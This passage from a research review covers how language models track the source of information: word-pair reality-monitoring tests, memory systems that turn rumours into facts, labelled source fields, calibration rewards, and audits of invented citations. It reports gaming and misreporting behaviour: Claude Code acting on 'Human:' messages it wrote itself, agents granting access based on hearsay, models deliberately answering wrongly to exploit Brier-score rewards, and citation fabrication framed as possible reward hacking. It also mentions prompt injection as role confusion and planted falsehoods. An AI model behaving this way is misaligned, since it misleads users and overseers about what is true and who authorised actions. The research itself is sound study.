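It isn't clear whether the model or the software around it causes these errors. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. The software might put the user's marker on the model's words, or the model might misread correct markers. Dwyer first blamed the software, but people have since reported similar errors with other products, often in very long conversations. A model may also write something like a marker. Young describes Claude Code sending itself messages that began with "Human:" while it monitored training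 runs, and then acting on them. Correct markers may not be enough, because *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that when a passage's style and its marker conflict, a model's internal representation of who is speaking mostly follows the style.

### A word-pair test

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) measured this ability with a test adapted from research on human memory. In half the trials, the user gives the model two related words and the model copies the second. In the other half, the user gives one word and the model makes up another to go with it. The model then says whether the second word came from the user or from itself, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

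The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one each of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, and arranged the conversation in three ways. In the first, the model did everything in a single reply. In the second, it did each part of the task in a separate turn, so it judged the source shortly after writing the word. In the third, a delayed test, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources.

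Without the delay, every model recognised all of its own words, but this took little memory because it had only just written them. Models did less well on the user's words, mainly because they sometimes copied those words incorrectly. If the user supplied "lake" and the model wrote "river", the model had some reason to call "river" its own word.

The delay reversed this pattern. Models correctly attributed 66% of the user's words but only 48% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues relate this to the richer detail in people's memories of things they perceived. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "the user" when unsure. A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on the user's words and 0% on its own. In 376 of 400 conversations without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 credited all of its own words to the user. People in similar tests also tend to mistake things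 they imagined for things they perceived.

Averaging the two scores removes the effect of this tendency, because a model that guessed would average 50% no matter how often it answered "the user". In some conversations, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

| Delayed test | User's words | Model's own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
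| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Feedback therefore made the models less likely to answer "the user", but it did not make them better at telling the sources apart overall. It also made them miscopy the user's words more often.

These averages hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues measured each model's ability to separate the sources with a standard statistic:

d′ = z(share of its own words it called its own) − z(share of the user's words it called its own)

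Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so d′ is zero for a model that can't tell the sources apart, even if it favours one answer. Without feedback, most models scored about zero. Llama 3.3 scored about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A model with no bias towards either answer would score 2.0 if it were right 84% of the time. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model scored about −0.95 after 10 pairs, meaning that it could partly tell the sources apart but systematically swapped their labels.

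Confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the delayed test, average confidence in right and wrong answers from the same conversation differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model gave the answer. Feedback made Llama 3.3 slightly more accurate after 10 pairs, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, counting ties as half. A user who checked only its least confident answers would have missed many of its mistakes.

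The models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than today's best. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default of the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the model may have lost the earliest words, which would be a different problem from misjudging their source.

### Signs of self-recognition in other models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked newer models whether earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55–68% in the main test, depending on the kind of text, where chance was 50%. That question is harder than whether a word came from the user, so these scores don't show how newer models would do on the word-pair test.

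Models may internally distinguish their own text from others' without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read replies to the same questions, some their own and some from the other models. Each model predicted the next words more confidently when reading its own replies. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Models that had only been pretrained did not show it, so the later training that makes a chat assistant seems to produce it. Models could sometimes tell when asked directly whether someone had inserted text into their replies, but they used a different internal mechanism.

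A model's confidence in predicting a text is an imperfect clue that it wrote the text, because other familiar text is also easy to predict. Tests that ask a model to pick out its own answer can also mislead. Lindsey cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it.

### How a rumour becomes a stored fact

In a single conversation, a model can look back at what each speaker said. An agent that works over many sessions usually can't, because the whole history would be too long or too expensive to put in its context. Instead, a language model saves short notes on each session. When a new question arrives, software searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the context. If a note leaves out who made a claim or how sure they were, the agent can't recover that information from the note.

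Memory systems are mostly designed to store short notes that help answer questions, so they can easily drop words like "reportedly". Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave mem0, a widely used memory system, the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". It stored a note saying she had become an administrator in late July or early August 2026. The note stated the rumour as fact and added a date that the original sentence didn't contain.

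How often this happens depends on the material. Kwon examined faulty notes from two collections. Of the 20 from conversations, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification, compared with 2 of the 29 (7%) from business emails. These are shares of the faulty notes, not of all notes. Kwon wrote the conversations to include hearsay, so 55% is probably too high for ordinary conversation.

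Most of the faulty email notes contained invented or inferred claims. According to one note, Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, but the email it was based on only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a similar error in personal assistants, where the system stores its own inference, such as "User has anxiety disorder", as though the user had stated it.

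Asking another language model to check the notes doesn't reliably catch lost qualifications. In one of Kwon's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of 20 notes that Kwon considered misleading. It often explained that the note had preserved the core fact, which was true, but the note had dropped the reason to doubt that fact.

### Labelled fields

In a small pilot for a later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) asked a model to restore the qualifications it had dropped from its notes. The model revised eight of ten notes, usually by adding an aside such as "(per informal report)". When it then compressed the notes for storage, it removed the asides again, so none of the stored memories improved. However, a few of the revised notes happened to put the qualification on a labelled line, and three of those four lines survived.

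Kwon then tested this with 60 invented claims. Each claim had two versions, one with its source and certainty in brackets and one with them in labelled fields. A model had to compress eight notes, most of them about unrelated matters, into either 25 or 12 words. A language model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether it presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified, or left it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the qualification 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. A second set of 60 claims, with the prediction registered in advance, gave almost the same difference on Haiku.

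The fields helped partly by stopping claims from being written as plain facts. This table shows what happened to the notes when Haiku had 25 words.

| Form of the note | Kept with its qualification | Stored as plain fact | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |

To find out why fields worked better, Kwon changed one feature of the notes at a time. Adding labels to the same separate lines raised retention by 9.7 percentage points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Lengthening the bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence didn't help on either model. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well as labelled fields, so the format may matter less than stating both plainly. But software can check whether a field is filled in much more easily than whether a sentence expresses doubt.

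The fields helped only slightly when the model had more room, and even with them Haiku lost most qualifications under these tight limits. The fields also worked badly for claims whose sources disagreed. In one case, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. The note had only one source field, so both attributions had to share it. Separate fields for each source might help, though Kwon didn't test this. Another option is to store the original messages alongside the summaries, as *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) does for group chats.

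### One note from storage to answer

Suppose that on 3 March a user tells an agent that Maria, a colleague, thinks the warehouse might close from 8 to 14 June. The agent stores this note:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The warehouse will close from 8 to 14 June |
| Source | Maria, as reported by the user |
| Certainty | Unconfirmed |
| Date | 3 March |

The memory system later shortens the note to "Warehouse closing 8–14 June; source: Maria; unconfirmed; 3 March". On 20 May, the user asks the agent to arrange a delivery for 10 June. A search for "warehouse" finds the note, and the software puts it in the agent's context. The agent can reply that Maria mentioned a possible closure in March, and offer to check with the warehouse before booking. If the note contained only "Warehouse closed 8–14 June", the agent might move the delivery and tell the supplier that the warehouse will be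 shut.

The fields also help if the claim turns out to be wrong. If the warehouse manager says in May that it will stay open, the agent can see that this is more recent and more direct than Maria's remark. If Maria explains that she meant a different warehouse, the agent can find and withdraw every note that relied on her. The note still can't show that Maria was right. *Eywa* (2026), which describes another memory system, likewise says that provenance shows that a source supports a claim, not that the claim is true.

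This could go wrong even if the note keeps its fields. The search might not use them, as in an example from *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for group conversations. Every stored message included its author's name, but the search returned three similar messages from one person and missed the request from the person asking the question. The agent might also find the right note but ignore its source.

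### Whether better notes lead to better answers

Kwon's experiment with labelled fields measured only what survived in storage. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how an agent used its stored notes when handling requests for access to files. The notes falsely listed Alice as an administrator, when she was allowed only to view files. The agent could grant each request, refuse it or refer the decision to someone else.

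When the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user lowered this substantially for only one model, to 47%, and attributing it to an official record made no difference. Tentative wording reduced wrongly granted requests much more. When the note said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, or that rumour had it she was, no model wrongly granted more than 40% of requests, and some granted none. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" just like a flat statement. In a follow-up test, a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, almost always discounted hearsay.

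Labelled fields help a qualification survive compression, but an agent may still overlook it beside a confidently worded claim. When Kwon attached a warning that nobody had verified the record, wrong decisions fell from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but stayed at 77% with two other models. An explicit instruction not to trust the note prevented wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to someone else, even when the note was right. A system might do better to store the fields and give the agent a tentative sentence made from them, such as "Maria thought the warehouse might close", though neither of Kwon's experiments tested this.

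Evidence suggests that preserving tentative wording improves decisions. When Kwon told the model that wrote the notes to keep the speaker's hedges and attributions, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted normally on statements the speaker had made confidently. When three of the models were given a reliable directory to check, they made the right decision every time. An accurate second source can therefore make up for a poor note.

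Memory systems can also take some of these decisions away from the model. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built a system for coding agents that ranks sources by fixed rules. User statements, tool results and code changes rank highest, then documents, and finally the agent's own messages. If a user says that a service runs on version 14 of a database and an old document lists version 12, the system keeps the document's claim on record but doesn't show it to the agent. The agent's guesses can never replace what the user said.

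With this system and a search of past messages, a model answered 91.1% of questions correctly on coding test data that the researchers had not used during development, compared with 83.3% when it was given the whole history. On LongMemEval, an existing test of long conversations, the two methods tied at 74.8%, but the new one used only 1% as much context. The researchers designed the coding test around outdated facts, conflicting sources and requests to delete information, which their system handles specially. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recording sources. The fixed ranking can also cause errors, because a new and correct document can't override an outdated statement from the user.

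Source records can also stop an agent from counting its own summaries as fresh evidence. If it retrieves a claim, summarises it and saves the summary, the next search may return both the original and the summary. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, found that repeated searches did no harm by themselves, but saving new versions of a claim after each search helped old claims crowd out later corrections. They labelled every version with its original source and allowed only one version from each source into the context. Together with rules that favoured verified corrections, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. But the corrections contained the right answers, so these figures don't show that grouping notes by source would help on its own.

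A correct note can become misleading when the reason for it changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) deals with this by recording what each stored judgement depends on, so an agent can check those reasons before relying on the judgement. In the main test, this method was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks, though it works only for reasons that someone has written down.

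## Whether source information improves stated uncertainty and honesty

A direct test of source memory would compare two models that differ only in whether they have source information. It would measure how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, how sensibly it abstains and how often it hallucinates. We found no such test of parametric knowledge. Khalifa and colleagues taught models to name sources, as did Huang and colleagues, but neither group measured calibration. *PRISM*, a benchmark by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), sorts hallucinations into missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. None of these categories concerns where a model learned something, although the benchmark's full title includes the words "Source Memory".

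### Showing a model its own training data

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, gave a model documents from its own training data and measured how well it abstained. They used Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, and searched that data for documents that answered each of about 51,000 trivia questions. The model was supposed to answer a question if they found such a document and say "I don't know" if they didn't.

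The RETAIN system fetches the ten training passages closest in meaning to the question. A version of Pythia trained to check whether a passage is enough to answer the question then assesses each one. If none is enough, the system responds "I don't know". Otherwise, another version of Pythia answers from the first suitable passage. The main score combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of answerable questions it got right. RETAIN scored 58.6, while the best of five methods that relied on the model's memory scored 40.1.

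That score mostly reflects accuracy, because only 594 of the 11,266 test questions were unanswerable. The published figures imply that RETAIN declined about 1,950 questions, including at least 1,350 that its training data could answer. The best rival declined only about ten. RETAIN also declined 87.6% of a separate set of 930 questions that even people can't answer.

The passages gave the model the answer as well as evidence that it had learned that answer, so this isn't a test of source memory. Kusuma and colleagues also gave the system a passage chosen in advance to answer the question. It scored 68.3 with passages from Pythia's training data and 60.6 with documents that came with the trivia questions. They conclude that a model makes better use of text it has already seen. But the gap could also arise because a language model had checked that the training passages answered the questions,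 while they describe no such check on the other documents.

Kusuma and colleagues found that the probabilities Pythia gave its answers looked almost the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, so a better signal could help a lot. They didn't ask the model to state its confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that counts of phrases in the training data added a little information to a model's own probabilities, but the counts missed paraphrases.

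### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by OpenAI researchers, explains hallucination without mentioning source memory. *Nature* later published a version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining. Suppose someone has to sort plausible statements into true and false ones, with equal numbers of each. A language model can do this job if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of false statements is at least:

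2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration and is small after ordinary pretraining. A model that misclassifies 20% of birthday statements will therefore produce false birthdays at least about 40% of the time, even if its training data contained no errors. It could avoid this by always saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer imitate its training text.

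The second part of the argument is that later training doesn't fix the problem because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four leading tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming (MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval) give no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

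They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

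If this account is right, source memory alone won't stop hallucination. A model that could detect that it had no source for an answer would still do best by guessing, like a student facing a multiple-choice question on a topic they never studied. But source memory could still help with the first part of the problem. If a model could identify which statements came from reliable documents, it might separate true statements from false ones more accurately, which would lower the minimum error rate.

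### Better confidence without sources

Several teams have improved abstention or calibration just by changing the training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward r for "I don't know". With r = 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on medical exam questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48%. Of the questions it still answered, it got about 82% right. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

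Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, or 65% when r is 0.3. IBM's smaller Granite model was right only 46.8% of the time before training, and with r = 0.3 it learned to decline every question. With r = 0, it declined 78% of them and got 15 of every 21 answers right, so it had some ability to tell which answers were likely to be right. *KARL* (2026) also warns that such fixed rewards can make a model abstain too much early in training and never recover. Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention.

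Stated confidence gives a user more information than a refusal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried telling a model the threshold t, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed, but it hardly responded to the number. They then had the model state a confidence c with each answer and gave it this reward, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

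y − (c − y)²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100% and 0.45 if it states 50%. The reward is highest when stated confidence matches accuracy, and it also rises as the model gets more answers right.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with rewards of this type. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved, averaged over all thresholds, when the model could abstain instead of answering every question. On a hard maths test, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for GPT-5. On factual questions, which Qwen3-4B wasn't trained on, its calibration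 error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly.

A poorly designed reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model can get the best possible score by always giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding a point for a right answer prevents this only if the Brier penalty isn't too large. If the penalty is doubled, for instance, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right scores better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. They found that models sometimes exploited such rewards on ordinary datasets.

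Prompts can also improve abstention without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for its confidence and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On questions about obscure facts, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%. When the researchers made it guess at the questions it had declined, they found that it had withheld 64% of its potential errors and 19% of its potential right answers. But keeping only its most confident answers worked slightly better, with 32% wrong at the same rate of abstention.

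### What a source could add

These results show that models already have some information about which answers are likely to be right, and that training with the right reward can teach them to use it. Source memory would have to improve on this strong baseline.

Source information could improve stated uncertainty and honesty when facts from good and bad sources look alike. Confidence training can teach a model that it is right 75% of the time on some kind of question. If half of those facts came from the handbook and half from the forum, and neither the questions nor the model's ordinary confidence distinguishes them, the training can't teach it to give 90% confidence for the handbook's facts and 60% for the forum's, but a record of the source could make this possible. If the forum's facts mostly concern different subjects from the handbook's, the model can learn the difference from the subject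 alone.

A model can also be very confident in a planted falsehood. Training on unrelated questions gives it no reason to lower that confidence, but a record of where the claim came from might.

A model can also abandon a high-confidence answer under pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. The answers held up better when the model's related knowledge was more consistent. In one test, in which other AI agents disagreed with the model or discussed a plausible wrong answer, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the most consistent related knowledge and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the least. This consistency can be used to estimate robustness without any information about sources.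 Source memory could still give a model a reason to prefer what it learned from a textbook over what a few other agents say, provided it compared the two sources.

### How often models invent references

References are a useful test of honesty because anyone can check whether a paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), one of the largest audits to date, checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The table gives the share judged false for six of the models, first under a strict matching rule and then under a looser one that accepts near matches.

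| Model | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser figures are probably closer to the rate of outright invention, because many of the supposed fakes are real papers with garbled details. When another model searched the web for 75 of the near matches, it found that 71 were real. The audit included only small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show how well those companies' best models do.

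Naser suggests that models invent references where their training data is thin. The strict rate was 26.6% for artificial intelligence, a field with many freely available papers, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where most journals charge for access. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work. The overall rates were 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic work, both well above the audit's average of 42%, so they presumably cover only some of the prompts. OpenAI's small model improved greatly between generations, but Anthropic's got slightly worse. The models gave no formal references in 3,030 replies to questions that didn't ask for them.

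This last result fits the incentive account, since a request for references creates pressure to supply some. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) tested this account on 12 versions of three open models, from the pretrained version to the finished assistant. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure. The test used 900 questions about court rulings and scientific papers, a third of them about works that don't exist.

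When the prompt asked for at least two references, the share of replies with a false or misused reference rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in models that had received further training after pretraining. In models with only pretraining, it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but mainly because these models rarely cite anything. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning references, the share for the further-trained models was 28.4 percentage points lower, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Part of the increase must come from the scoring, which counted a reply as bad if any of its references was false or misused, because replies to the request for references contained more references.

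Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It rated the trained models' replies higher 86% of the time, mostly because they had more citations. A human rater who didn't check references might do the same and so reward invention. But Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure works that do exist, and it didn't. The models may also have just been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's answer to whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

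Telling the model that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of replies with any reference from 67.7% to 31.9%. This suggests that some invented references result from what the model infers the user wants, which source memory wouldn't change.

### Asking again

A model's own answers can often expose a false reference. For example, if a model cites an invented paper, it is likely to give different names when asked several times who wrote it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists *Do language models know when they're hallucinating references?* (Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai, 2024) among the papers showing that inconsistent answers to related questions can reveal hallucinations.

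Naser found a similar pattern by repeating the original request three times. References that a model gave only once were real 28.6% of the time, while those it gave at least twice were real 88.9% of the time. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. References from only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for those from at least three.

These checks work without any record of where the model learned about the paper, because a model that has invented a title has little to keep its answers about it consistent. They probably work best for famous papers, which the models strongly favoured, and could reject a real but obscure one. They would also miss a false reference that appears many times in the training data, as a planted one might.

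The results also matter for honesty, because a model has poor grounds for presenting a reference as fact if it would give a different one on the next attempt. It could express this uncertainty without source memory, either by sampling several answers before replying or by learning to predict how consistent its answers would be.

### A source is a claim about the model

Suppose a chatbot says that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and that it learned this from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The second claim is about the chatbot rather than the world. A reader can look up whether the encyclopedia mentions the discovery, but the chatbot may have learned the date from a school website. Its claim about its source would then be false, even though the date is right and the encyclopedia agrees. Afendulev and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a model's report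 of its source as "a claim about how the answer was produced".

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model that says "I am uncertain" may be copying what people write in similar situations rather than checking its own state. A model that says "I learned this from Britannica" could be copying in the same way.

Training a model to name sources could therefore give it a new way to mislead. The training rewards naming a source that fits the answer, and a plausible guess may fit as well as a remembered source. Suppose a reader knows that the handbook is right 90% of the time and the forum 60%, and the model wrongly credits a forum claim to the handbook. The reader will be 90% confident in the claim, instead of the 75% they would have given an unsourced one. Over many such claims, the reader's Brier score would rise from 0.26 to 0.33, so the false source is worse than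 none in this example. The model could mislead in this way without intending to, and Naboulsi explicitly draws no conclusion about intent from invented references.

Developers can check claims about training sources more easily than most things a model says about itself. They can look up whether the document a model names was in the training data and whether it contains the fact. If a fact is invented and appears in only one document, they know the model must have learned it there. They could also train a second model without the document to see whether the answer changes. They could then reward true statements about sources and penalise false ones.

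This reply is strong for facts with one source, but weaker for facts that appear on thousands of pages, where removing one page changes nothing. Ordinary users also can't search private training data. It would be safer for the model to say "*Britannica* supports this" unless tests had shown that it could tell where it learned things. That statement is less informative, but the reader can check it.

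### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate the effect of source memory from the effects of better study material and better incentives.

1. Researchers invent several thousand facts and several publishers. They could adapt the 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles that Li and colleagues wrote for *DataDignity*. Every publisher covers the same subjects in the same style, but some are right 90% of the time and others 60%.
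2. They prepare three versions of the text. One gives the true publisher and document number with every passage, one has no identifiers, and one has identifiers shuffled at random. All three restate each fact equally often and in the same words, a control that Active Indexing lacked.
3. They add unlabelled text giving the correct answers for a fifth of the facts, so that a model can learn which publishers to trust.
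4. They train copies of one model on each version. Half of the copies then receive confidence training on separate facts, with a reward like Wu and colleagues' and the option to decline. This gives six groups, and each needs several training runs.
5. They ask about the remaining facts without mentioning a publisher. The model answers with a confidence or declines. In a separate question, it names its source or says that it doesn't know.
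6. In further runs, they plant false claims, some under an unreliable publisher's name and some under a reliable one's. They measure how much each group's belief in those claims rises.

The main measures would be the Brier score and its resolution term, calculated both for an even mix of publishers and for questions about only one publisher. To compare abstention fairly, the researchers should also measure each group's error rate when every group declines the same share of questions.

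In the handbook and forum example, perfect source memory would be expected to improve the Brier score by 0.0225. A paired comparison on about 230 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting this gain. If the publishers were right 80% and 70% of the time, the comparison would need about 2,300 questions to have the same chance of detecting the gain. Differences between training runs could easily hide a small effect, so more runs would be needed even with more questions.

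| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True identifiers help even without confidence training | The model uses sources without further incentive |
| True identifiers help only with confidence training | The model stores useful source information but needs a reason to use it |
| Confidence training works equally well with and without identifiers | The model's ordinary confidence is already as informative |
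| True and shuffled identifiers help equally | The extra text helps, whatever it says |
| The model names sources correctly but its Brier score doesn't improve | It remembers sources but doesn't use them to judge claims |

Models with true identifiers should resist planted falsehoods from the unreliable publisher better than the other groups do, but they may more readily believe falsehoods planted under the reliable publisher's name. The researchers could then tell each model that someone had taken over the reliable publisher and name the affected documents. A model that can use its source memory should lose confidence in the claims from those documents and keep its other beliefs.

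Researchers could run this experiment on a small open model, but it would be less informative about models trained on labelled web pages from the start of pretraining, where sources overlap, copy one another and change over time.
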